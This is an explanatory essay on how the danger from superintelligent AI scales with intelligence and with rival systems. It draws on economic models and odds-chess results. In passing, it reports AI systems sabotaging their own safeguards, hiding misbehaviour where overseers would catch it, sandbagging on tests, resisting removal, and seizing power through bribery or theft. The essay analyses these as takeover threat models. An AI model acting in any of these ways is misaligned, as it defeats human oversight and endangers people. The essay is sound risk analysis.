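# How the danger from superintelligent AI changes as intelligence scales, and what rival systems do to it

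## What would it mean for the danger to grow, shrink or stay balanced?

A superintelligent AI would think better than people do about nearly everything. Nobody has built one yet, but suppose developers build one and then keep building better ones. The danger to people might rise with every step, or each step might add less danger than the one before. A third possibility is that rival systems, and the defenses people build with them, improve at the same pace and cancel each gain. People who take such machines seriously disagree about which to expect, partly because they use the same words for different things.

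Intelligence here means the ability to find actions that achieve goals across many kinds of task. A general uses intelligence when she works out how to win with the army she has, but the army itself is a resource, not part of her intelligence. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses the word more loosely, for the cluster of abilities, such as planning, learning and communicating, that lets humans reshape their surroundings. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes, including against opposition, so a dull king has more power than a brilliant prisoner.

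A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including the work of chemists, lawyers and generals. A program that beats everyone at chess doesn't qualify if it can do nothing else.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers or users did not intend. In Carlsmith's example, an AI running an electrical grid that should serve two towns sends power to only one of them during certain storms, because something is wrong with its objectives. He distinguishes this from incompetence, as when a trading program has the right aim but loses money because it misjudges a stock. He thinks the grid AI is much less dangerous than one that hacks into extra computers or resists when people try to take the grid away from it.

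*The Polarity Problem*, a draft philosophy paper by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, calls an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) makes much the same distinction, and adds that until recently most discussion assumed a single system.

A unipolar outcome usually comes about through what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals together. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the term more strictly, as having an effective countermeasure against every move opponents could make. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* suggests that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could give an advantage as lopsided as the one in the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led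 coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. The comparison is only partial, because the coalition defeated one army rather than all its possible rivals together.

### What makes a system dangerous

How dangerous a system is depends on whether it would act against people, what it could do if it did, and who could stop it, either by limiting its access or by opposing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes nearly the same split for scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The system needs sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. That opportunity depends mostly on what people give the system access to. An AI with access to cloud computing can try to copy itself to new machines, for example, while a customer-service chatbot can't. Carlsmith puts more weight on opposition. He argues that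 the success of a bid for power depends on the system's absolute capability and also on the constraints and adversaries it meets, and that some of those adversaries may be other AIs.

Nor does the harmful inclination have to originate in the system. A person may simply instruct it to do harm.

A gain in intelligence can push these factors in opposite directions. The clearest recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic gave to a limited set of customers in April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes it as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, and also rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In the system card, the document of test results that accompanies a model, Anthropic reported that behaviors related to deception had fallen by more than half compared with its predecessor, Claude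 Opus 4.6. Reckless or destructive actions were unusually rare too, but those that did occur tended to have worse consequences than the same lapses in weaker models. The company put the added risk down to greater capability and to the new uses that capability opens up. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, picked out the company's own comparison: a careful, seasoned mountain guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice. (People presumably follow the seasoned guide up harder mountains.)

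Anthropic was evaluating its own model, and the evaluation has gaps. When testers started the model partway through a task in which it had apparently already sabotaged its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. Anthropic also admitted that it is hard to reproduce in automated tests the long working sessions in which the worst behavior had appeared. Still, the case shows that one system can be both better aligned and more dangerous.

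Carlsmith raises a further complication. Weaker systems tend to misbehave where people will catch them, but more capable ones can predict which attempts people will detect and correct, so the number of visible incidents may fall whether or not the systems' aims have improved. Anthropic says it found no significant evidence of coherent misaligned goals in Mythos Preview, so this worry is more about how to interpret a trend across many models than about that one.

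### The three answers

Anthropic bases its risk estimate on a simple observation: for a model to cause harm it must attempt something harmful, and the attempt must succeed. In symbols,

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

The second term covers both what the system can do and who could stop it. The table uses invented figures to compare an old system with a more intelligent one that attempts harm half as often.

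| | Attempts | Share that succeed | Harms per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 1 in 1,000 tasks | 1% | 1 |
| New system, defenses unchanged | 1 in 2,000 tasks | 5% | 2.5 |
| New system, defenses improved | 1 in 2,000 tasks | 2% | 1 |
| New system, extra intelligence buys little | 1 in 2,000 tasks | 1.2% | 0.6 |

Danger grows if each gain in intelligence adds more to what AI systems could do against people than people, their defenses and rival systems add to what could stop them, and no improvement in the systems' inclinations makes up the difference. Bostrom is the best-known advocate of the view that danger grows. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), which disputes his conclusion, describes his claim that once the front-runner becomes a superintelligence, it will have a decisive strategic advantage and could make its lead permanent by disabling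 the competing projects.

Danger shrinks if further gains in intelligence make systems safer faster than they make them stronger. If each gain instead adds a little less power than the one before, the *additional* danger per step shrinks, but the total still rises slowly. The last row of the table shows a fall only because attempts have halved. At the old rate of attempts it would read 1.2, slightly worse than at the start. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that intelligence may bring less power than people expect. She doubts that greater intelligence reliably beats other advantages such as money, allies and social standing, but she ends by calling existential risk from AI (the risk that it destroys humanity's long-term prospects) a reasonable concern.

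Danger stays balanced if gains in intelligence have equal effects for rivals and defenders. Two sides can become smarter by the same amount and still end up less secure if the extra intelligence helps attackers more. This depends on the offense-defense balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending at given levels of investment. Pure advocates of this answer are hard to find. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein come nearest, tentatively judging that people would be safer among several superintelligences than under one, but they argue that balance would be good, not that it will happen.

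The table leaves out how bad each harm is and how much people use the system. If the new system is so useful that people give it ten times as many tasks, then even in the last row's case it causes six times as much harm as the old one.

### Two kinds of returns

Much of the argument depends on "returns to intelligence", a phrase with two meanings. Here it means the additional power or output that a given gain in intelligence produces. The other meaning, which we call "returns to reinvestment", is the additional intelligence a system gains by using what it has to improve itself or its successors. A growth equation can describe this second process, which partly determines whether a lead widens.

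An AI system's ability to improve itself can be completely separate from its ability to affect the world. A system might make itself far more capable every month and still have to wait years for the results of a clinical trial. Conversely, a system that can't improve itself might already plan well enough to win a war.

Debaters often move from claims about how fast an AI improves to claims about how much power it gains, usually without saying so. In the argument for a single dominant AI, as *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* lays it out, the front-runner quickly becomes a superintelligence and therefore holds a decisive strategic advantage. Evidence that an AI can reinvest its gains in improving itself could support the first step, but the second is about power and needs its own evidence. The paper objects on roughly these grounds, since a superintelligence might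 not gain a large enough advantage. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* combines both steps in one definition, in which an agent keeps improving itself until it gains a decisive strategic advantage.

Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. Grace points out that feedback loops run at very different speeds, and that technology has long helped to improve technology without causing explosive growth. That is a good reason to doubt a sudden leap, but it is weak evidence about how much a superintelligence could do if it arrived slowly. She treats doubts about a superintelligence's power as a separate objection, which seems right. Carlsmith thinks self-improvement could peter out and still leave serious risk.

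### A quantity without a unit

Intelligence has no natural unit, and nobody has a standard like the meter for saying that one mind is ten times as smart as another. Carlsmith notes that intelligence has many dimensions but doesn't think this rules out comparison, since houses also differ in many ways and a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. That argument justifies calling one mind "more intelligent" than another, but it doesn't give a meaning to "ten times more intelligent" or "diminishing returns".

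Even in chess, which has an agreed scale of skill, the returns to skill can accurately be described as constant, diminishing or increasing, depending on the measure. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated level with an opponent expects to score 50 percent, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 400 points raises that to about 91 percent, 800 points to 99 percent, and 1,200 points to 99.9 percent. These three steps are equal in rating points, but the gains in expected score shrink from 41 percentage points to 8 to less than 1. The odds grow tenfold with each step, from even to 10 to 1, then 100 to 1, then 1,000 to 1.

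This problem is general. If power rises with the logarithm of a test score, each tenfold increase in the score adds the same amount of power, so returns look steeply diminishing. If the logarithm of the score is reported instead, returns become constant, even though the systems haven't changed.

If one system is more dangerous to people than its predecessor, that remains true however their intelligence is scored. Claims that danger has grown or stayed level therefore make sense without a unit of intelligence. But the claim that each gain in intelligence matters less than the last compares the sizes of gains, so anyone making it has to say what they are holding fixed, such as a unit of computing power, a dollar or a year of research.

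Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model conflict between AIs in terms of time. Their model depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how long a defense takes, and how far the second system lags behind the first. It has no separate quantity for intelligence, which matters only through its effect on those durations. This is sensible, but it leaves the hard part, which is estimating the durations.

Even existing AI systems are hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls research on measuring AI capabilities immature and fragmented. Many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) fail to measure the skill they are meant to assess, for instance because a model can reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. In some experiments, models have scored below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. So it can be unclear even how two systems rank, although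 ranking them requires no unit of measurement.

### Danger to whom?

A system can threaten people or other AI systems, and an argument about one danger may have little bearing on the other. Most discussion of balance concerns rival systems. If no superintelligence can overpower the rest, each is safe from the others, but that does not automatically make people safe.

Carlsmith argues that many misaligned systems of comparable ability, competing and bargaining among themselves, could leave humans permanently without power just as one dominant system could. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, which have lost any say over their future even though no single human or institution rules the world. His concern is whether humans have been left out. He considers the human position tenuous, however many systems there are, if nearly all the most capable ones seek power in ways nobody intended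 and also drive most scientific and economic growth.

A superintelligence that reliably did what its operators wanted might disable every competing project, and whether the public was also harmed would depend entirely on those operators. For this reason, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) treats the choice between one system and many as a dilemma. It argues that a single system would hold absolute power over humanity, which would greatly tempt anyone able to abuse it, while competition among several could go very badly for at least some people, in ways that are very hard to predict.

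## How much real-world power does additional intelligence buy?

How much power an AI system gains from extra intelligence depends on what else a task requires, such as a laboratory, an army or people's cooperation, and on whether the system can get these things.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics to make this question more precise. If an air force has run out of planes, the marginal return to pilots (what one more pilot adds) is close to zero. Amodei wants people to ask, in the same way, how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

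### What holds intelligence back

The first limit he lists is the speed of the outside world. Cells can take days or weeks to grow, trials in people often take years, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. A project such as finding a cancer cure may therefore have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can shorten.

Data can also run short. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but accelerators produce too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

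Other things are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows exponentially with the length of the forecast. If errors grew tenfold every day, for example, each extra day of forecast would require measurements ten times as precise, so a millionfold gain in precision would extend the forecast by only six days.

The last two limits are people and physics. Laws, habits and governments slow change, sometimes for good reasons. Physics sets limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome, such as the speed of light.

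Amodei drew up this list for AI that respects human limits. He acknowledges that a system willing to break laws and hurt people would escape many of the human constraints. It might also spend less time waiting. Much of the time in drug development goes into showing that a treatment is safe and effective, and someone making a poison can skip most of that.

### Can intelligence itself top out?

These limits all lie outside the system. The AI researcher François Chollet suggested in March 2026 that intelligence also has a limit of its own. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he wrote in a series of posts that the economics writer Noah Smith discusses on his blog, Noahpinion. Chollet thinks improving intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than like adding height to a tower, the way people usually picture it. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, more polishing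 changes very little.

Likewise, an engine that turns 90 percent of its fuel's energy into motion can become at most a ninth more efficient, whoever designs it. Chollet doesn't claim that individual humans have reached the bound, and he grants that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of those by using computers as tools.

Smith thinks there is a bound because a mind can't extract more information from data than the data contain. He quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call what remains unpredictable "irreducible error". If a bent coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, anyone who knows this can call 60 percent of the tosses correctly, and a genius can't do better without learning something about the individual tosses. Narayanan and Kapoor think election forecasting is close to this, and they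 predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at it, particularly people working in teams with simple software. In chess, by contrast, human limitations are severe, and machines have far surpassed people.

How much room there is above the human level, which Grace calls headroom, thus depends on the task. Tic-tac-toe has none, because people can already play it perfectly. Forks have very little, because existing ones provide perhaps 95 percent of the value a fork could. She expects more headroom where people think inefficiently or where thinking time is the bottleneck. She guesses that there is a lot overall, though she says this isn't obvious.

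She also points out that competitive tasks are an exception. A slightly better negotiator may win the whole contract, whereas a slightly better fork is worth only slightly more. Further skill remains useful as long as the opponent keeps improving. This matters a great deal for the danger from AI because taking power from people is a competitive task.

Smith separately replies to Chollet that AI could transform the economy without being much smarter than a person. A company can run more copies of an AI system by building more data centers, but nobody can quickly increase the number of human minds. Computers can also find patterns too diffuse for any person to grasp or explain, as language models have done with human language. Some of this would count as intelligence under the definition used here, so the disagreement is partly about words. More copies can do more thinking, but that thinking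 is still subject to the limits on Amodei's list.

### From diminishing returns to no takeover

In Gray Mirror's *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, programmer and political blogger Curtis Yarvin claims that AI poses no risk at all, because the smartest people alive are already near the point where more intelligence adds little power.

Yarvin describes two limits on the power of intelligence. First, a superintelligence that needs a system administrator to do something has to send him a message, and he will act only on messages that make sense to him and come through a channel he trusts. What it can get him to do therefore depends more on his mind than on its own. Second, intelligence can't replace missing facts. A brilliant AI that had never seen the Emperor of China's nose could make an excellent guess at its length by studying portraits of his relatives, but the emperor's doctor,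 who can measure it with calipers, would always be more accurate.

Both of Yarvin's points are true, but his conclusion doesn't follow from them. An administrator might act on a fake email from the boss, as other people have. If the doctor has measured the nose, an AI could bribe him or steal his notes. Yarvin also believes that few useful patterns remain for a smarter mind to find. One of his readers offered Log4Shell as a counterexample. This flaw sat unnoticed for years in widely used open-source software and let attackers run their own programs on other people's servers. Finding it took someone looking in the right place, not superhuman intelligence, and nobody knows how many more such flaws there are.

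Richard Hanania, who calls himself a complete novice on AI, is far less sure in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* The title refers to Bostrom's thought experiment in which a machine built to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Hanania observes that returns to intelligence can diminish because a problem is too easy, like multiplying 5 by 5, or too hard, like predicting the size of the world economy in 2250. He suspects that most problems are one or the other, and that taking over the world is one of the hard ones.

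Hanania's best argument for this is that a machine can't practice taking over the world the way it can practice chess. A program can master chess by playing against itself an enormous number of times, because a simulated game of chess is a real game of chess. A simulation of the world may be wrong, and to find out, the machine would have to test it on reality, which takes the kind of control it is trying to gain. It could scheme one step at a time instead, but the steps get harder, and a machine that can manipulate a few engineers can't necessarily take over a state. Hanania concludes that a really smart machine would see this and settle for making its company more efficient.

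This is a reason to doubt that any detailed master plan would work. It seems to be a weaker reason to doubt opportunism, since coup plotters and conquerors have taken over societies they couldn't accurately simulate. Each step may be harder than the last, but each success also brings money, staff or access that makes the next step easier, and Hanania doesn't weigh these effects against each other.

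Grace has a different objection, which is that individual intelligence was never the main source of human power. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean because of what people in between discovered and passed on. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Among people living today, she reports, those with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those with an average IQ, a useful advantage but far short of world domination.

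If Grace is right, an AI somewhat smarter than any person should not be able to outdo a whole society. That is good evidence against a sudden takeover by a single, moderately superhuman system. It is much weaker evidence against a takeover by a large population of such systems, as Grace acknowledges. She thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and coordinating with one another.

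Someone can also believe in diminishing returns to intelligence and still be worried. In Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, the level of AI that raises "civilizational concerns" is the same level whose limits he had described earlier. AI at that level is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. If that is already enough for a catastrophe, it hardly matters that the next increase in intelligence would add less.

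### A model with a ceiling

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a working paper for the Brookings Institution, model how steeply the returns to intelligence might diminish and what that depends on. They divide the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. The physical sector covers work that needs bodies, machines or someone's presence, including surgery and classroom teaching. The intelligence sector covers work people could do remotely. In their model, physical inputs change the world and intelligence makes those changes less wasteful, so more intelligence adds nothing once there is no waste left to remove.

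Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how easily one input can replace the other. Below 1 the inputs are complements, like planes and pilots, and a fixed amount of one puts a ceiling on output. Above 1 they are substitutes and there is no ceiling. As an illustration, take an elasticity of 0.5 and give the two inputs equal weight:

output = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/I)

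K is the physical input and I is the intelligence input. If K stays at 1, the term 0.5/I shrinks toward zero as I grows, so output climbs toward 1/0.5, or 2. The table compares this with two cases in which intelligence replaces physical input more easily. Kording and Marinescu try the elasticity of 1.33 in their own simulations.

| Intelligence input | Output, complements (elasticity 0.5) | Output, substitutes (elasticity 1.33) | Output, perfect substitutes |
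|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.72 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 18.8 | 50.5 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

In the complements column, a system with 100 units of intelligence produces only 9 percent more than one with 10. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, it produces about nine times as much.

Kording and Marinescu measure AI by effective computing power, which includes improvements in algorithms, so "ten times the intelligence" means something like ten times the cognitive work, not an IQ of 1,000.

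The result depends on how easily physical and intelligence inputs can replace each other, which nobody has measured. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that they have no direct measurement, and their baseline elasticity of 0.6 is an estimate for equipment and workers in American manufacturing. Manufacturing is a questionable stand-in, since factory workers supply physical labor as well as intelligence. The height of the ceiling is even less certain, because it also depends on the weight given to physical input, which they set at 20 percent for illustration. With that weight and their elasticity, an economy that starts with one unit of each input has a ceiling of about 11, compared with 2 in the example above. (This figure is calculated from their formula and is not their forecast.) The model therefore gives a good reason to expect a ceiling if the inputs are complements, but it doesn't establish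 how high the ceiling is.

They also collect evidence that returns diminish in practice. Information technology added at most about one percentage point to annual growth at its height in the 1990s and 2000s, even though computing power grew exponentially. In Denmark, workers who used AI chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time. American users reported saving 5.4 percent in late 2024, or 1.4 percent averaged over the whole workforce. Experiments on particular jobs found much larger gains, from 15 to 56 percent. This evidence is consistent with a ceiling on returns, but also with a slow start, in which firms take years to reorganize around a new tool. And we can infer little from 2024 chatbots about what the same firms could do with a much stronger system.

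### Bottlenecks in research

Research deserves separate treatment, because new technology is one of the main ways in which intelligence could become power. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a research project as a large set of tasks, such as choosing a question, running experiments and writing code. The rate of progress is a kind of average of how much gets done on each task:

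rate of progress ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output on a single task, and θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. If θ were 1, the formula would give an ordinary average, and a huge improvement on a few tasks would raise the whole average. Jones mostly uses θ = −1, which gives the harmonic mean and keeps the result close to the smallest values. The elasticity is then 0.5, as in the example above.

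Suppose that machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, while people keep all the others. In this model, progress becomes only 2.25 times as fast. It speeds up by a factor of 1.5 because the machines' tasks no longer slow research down, and by another factor of 1.5 because the third of the budget previously spent on machines can now pay for people's work. After that, progress is limited by how fast people work. If AI does only half of the machines' tasks, because telescopes, centrifuges and other equipment do the rest, the speed-up falls to 1.44.

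The result changes dramatically when AI also takes over tasks that people do now. The speed-ups below again assume infinitely capable machines.

| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

In this model, the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does each one. A tenfold speed-up, Jones's definition of transformative AI, is impossible until AI takes over roughly half of the human tasks. Once it has taken over 80 percent, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now to reach that speed-up.

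To argue that θ = −1 is plausible, Jones cites his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It seemed to be negative in all of them, with a typical value of about −1. That study varied the people on a team rather than the machines, so its estimates may not apply to AI. Jones also gives an example from economics, his own field. A computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much.

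Superintelligence, though, belongs near the bottom of the table in any field where thinking is most of the work. Jones expects it could greatly speed up progress in pure mathematics or software design, but perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics, where experiments take up much of the effort. He adds that slow fields would hold back the whole economy, since people need food and housing as well as software. This limit is more reassuring about runaway economic growth than about danger, because a system looking for a weapon needs progress in only one field.

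### Getting past the ceiling

The saturation model holds physical input fixed, which is roughly right for a whole economy. Kording and Marinescu report that capital input in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024, a rate that doubles it about every 21 years. But a single system could buy, rent or steal existing factories, or persuade their owners to use them on its behalf, without waiting for new ones to be built.

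In the illustration, raising physical input from 1 to 10 increases output from 1 to 1.82 for a system with one unit of intelligence, and from 1.98 to 18.2 for a system with 100 units. Because intelligence and physical input are complements, a system that gains almost nothing from further thinking can gain a great deal from further resources. A system stuck at its ceiling would therefore have an unusually strong reason to acquire them, which is probably the most serious problem with using diminishing returns as an argument for safety.

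The same numbers are also somewhat reassuring. A side with one unit of intelligence and ten of physical input produces 1.82, almost as much as the 1.98 of a rival with a hundred times the intelligence and a tenth of the resources. People start with nearly all the physical resources, and they can be careful about handing them over. Grace notes that AI systems might earn no wages, since their owners would receive the proceeds of their work, and that people could deny them property and legal rights. It is easier to study how far intelligence can make up for a shortage of resources in games, for instance when a chess engine starts without some of its pieces.

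Amodei expects bottlenecks to limit intelligence everywhere at first, and expects intelligence to overcome many of them over time, though never the limits set by physical law. For example, scientists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or design clinical trials that finish sooner. In the model, such discoveries either raise physical productivity or raise the elasticity by turning physical tasks into intellectual ones.

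His evidence comes from biology, where he thinks returns to intelligence are high. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in the field, and that more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. A small number of scientists make most of them, often repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Some could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. These cases are suggestive, but they don't measure the returns to intelligence, and missed opportunities are much easier to spot in hindsight. He thinks AI will probably improve AI too, but that the same limits outside intelligence will make this matter less than people imagine.

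Even a permanent ceiling may not protect the weaker system. If the two systems with outputs of 1.98 and 1.82 compete repeatedly, and each one's chance of winning a round is proportional to its output, the smarter system wins 52 percent of rounds on average. Over 1,001 independent rounds, it has about a 91 percent chance of winning the majority. A 9 percent lead in output could therefore matter little in a single battle but be close to decisive over a long series of trades, lawsuits or hacking attempts. The lead would matter less if the loser could learn from each round, or if the first round settled everything.

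The possible gain from more intelligence also depends on where people are on the curve. Returns can diminish eventually without having diminished already. If people are at 1 on the intelligence scale in the illustration, unlimited intelligence could only double their output. If they are at 0.01, their output is about 0.02, and the ceiling of 2 is about a hundred times higher. Yarvin's argument works only if people are near the top, and his examples don't establish that. Comparisons among humans can't settle it either, because they cover only the short stretch of the curve where humans are.

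### Evidence from coding and the laboratory

Additional intelligence should be especially useful in software, since programmers need little more than computers and time. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, whose findings MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Most of the extra coding activity evidently did not lead to more released software.

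If both figures describe the same developers, and if coding combines with everything else as in the illustration, then coding has a weight of about 36 percent in producing a release. Unlimited coding would then raise the number of releases by at most 56 percent. This calculation is rough and assumes a formula, but it shows how a very large gain at one stage can produce only a modest gain in the final output.

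The developers were using AI as a tool, so people presumably still had to decide what to build, check the result and persuade others to use it. A superhuman system might take over much of that work, which is the step that lifts the ceiling in Jones's model. The study can't show what would happen then. The flat downloads may be harder to change, since users have limited time to try new software, but a system seeking power wouldn't necessarily need downloads.

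A trial in biology tested AI assistance on tasks that involve more physical work. Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026 that they had randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with or without AI models from mid-2025. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. Random assignment makes this comparison fairer than most, and the results give no sign that access to AI made beginners competent at laboratory work.

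But the percentages represent only about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate, so it can't rule out a substantial benefit. It also used models that AI companies have since surpassed, and it tested whether beginners could carry out the advice themselves. A superhuman system might direct experienced technicians or laboratory robots instead, and then a beginner's lack of manual skill would no longer be the bottleneck.

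## What do contests between unequal players show about intelligence against resources?

A strong chess player who wants an even game against a weak one can give odds, which means starting with some pieces missing. The rest of the game stays the same, so odds chess tests how large a shortage of resources better play can overcome. Nobody can run that experiment on a war or a coup, so people who argue about AI have often used chess instead.

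Chess also has the Elo scale. Ratings come from past results, and the difference d between two of them predicts the higher-rated player's score:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

This formula gives the 91 percent mentioned earlier for a lead of 400 points. The result depends only on the gap between the ratings, so a player rated 1500 should do exactly as well against one rated 1100 as an engine (a chess-playing program) rated 3500 does against one rated 3100. If two rivals both gain 2,000 points, neither gains an advantage over the other. This is true by definition, so it doesn't show that equal progress keeps rivals balanced. Ratings only record who beats whom, and two rivals who make the same improvements may not gain the same number of points.

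### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing against the chess engine Stockfish 14 with some of its pieces removed. He puts his own rating at about 1100 and the engine's at 3549, which would give him a one in 1.3 million chance of winning a normal game. He won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen, about half when it started without both bishops, and about one in fifty when it started without a rook.

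At queen odds, he tried to avoid blunders and trade pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1 point and a queen 9, he began with 39 points of material against Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30 percent. If the two sides trade off all their bishops and knights, his lead grows to 27 against 18, or 50 percent, and Stockfish has far fewer pieces left to set traps with.

titotal did poorly when Stockfish was missing a rook, even though that handicap is nominally only one point less than two missing bishops. He points out that a rook spends the opening shut in a corner, so he was in effect playing the opening on equal terms. By the time his extra rook could move freely, Stockfish had usually won back most of his lead, so the extra resource came too late to help much.

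These are small samples. The rook result rests on a single win, and nine wins in ten games are compatible with a true win rate as low as 55 percent. titotal reasonably concluded that some shortages of resources are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome.

But his numbers suggest that either handicaps work very differently against engines or Stockfish was playing far below its rating. He quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who has given knight odds to many students and estimates that a player rated 1400 can give a knight to one rated 1100 and have an even game. Two bishops are worth roughly twice as much as a knight, yet here they seemed to make up for a gap of almost 2,450 points.

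### Engines trained to play from behind

Stockfish's developers had built it for even games. Volunteers at Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine project, later built versions for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they trained a neural network on knight-odds games between an earlier version of Leela and an engine that imitates strong human players. The new version then played the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman without one of its knights, winning 14 games, drawing 2 and losing 2.

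A sister program, LeelaQueenOdds, plays anyone who challenges it on the chess site Lichess. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, from early 2024, estimated its strength without a queen at about 1800 in rapid games, which last roughly ten minutes or more a side. In December of that year, Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) gave a range of 2000 to 2700, depending on how much time the players had. titotal's Lichess rating for rapid games was 1600. Against a bot rated 2000 on the same scale, the Elo formula predicts a score of 0.09 for him, when he had scored 0.9 against Stockfish with the same handicap. (Nobody seems to have arranged the match.)

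Stockfish is stronger than Leela in ordinary chess. It won a 100-game match between them in 2025 by 36 wins to 21, with 43 draws, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). So titotal's experiment had measured a weakness of one program, and it badly understated what a strong player could do without a queen. Tests could understate an AI system's abilities in the same way, since a system may fail to get past a safeguard only because nobody has trained it to do so.

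Several matches against much stronger players followed. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reported two blitz matches (games of a few minutes) against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes an event played at slow, classical speed on November 29, 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers a public challenge in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without one knight.

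| Human side | Leela's handicap | Speed | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenderman | Knight | Rapid | 15 out of 18 |
| Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 14 out of 16 |
| Nakamura | Rook | Blitz | 9.5 out of 14 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | Classical | 22 out of 31 |
| Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | Queen for a knight | Blitz | 14 out of 34 |

The Jerusalem event is the best evidence of these. The players sat together at a club, which ruled out cheating, and prize money gave them a reason to try. Leela played 31 of the 38 games at rook odds, meaning it started without a rook. Of those, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, playing at blitz speed on a home computer that handled up to a dozen games at once. A score of 22 out of 31 corresponds to a lead of 155 points in the Elo formula. The humans' average rating was 2166, so Leela played like someone rated 2321. Many of the humans were teenagers,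 who tend to be stronger than their ratings. No human won a game with less than 97 percent accuracy, which Lichess calculates by checking each move against Stockfish's analysis, and some lost with 90 to 92 percent.

Online results are more plentiful but harder to trust. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a chess enthusiast's analysis of another bot's games, argues that they make the engine look stronger than it is. People who start winning stop playing or move on to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing keep coming back. Players also tend to copy Leela's quick pace and so play worse than usual. A spike in one graph came from a single user who had played more than a thousand games.

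Handicaps still matter a lot. One reader of that post, who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess, beat the bot within a few tries when it started without its bishops and knights. Xiong won his match 20 to 14, but he was the only player to finish ahead in a challenge that several grandmasters entered.

Longer games also favor the player with more material. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that its bot, when giving rook odds, plays at about 2909 in blitz against top grandmasters, but at only 2321 in the classical games in Jerusalem. Humans play better with more time in any kind of chess, but this gap of about 600 points is somewhat larger than the usual 500. A player with more material mainly needs to avoid mistakes, and extra time helps a lot with that.

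### Playing the opponent

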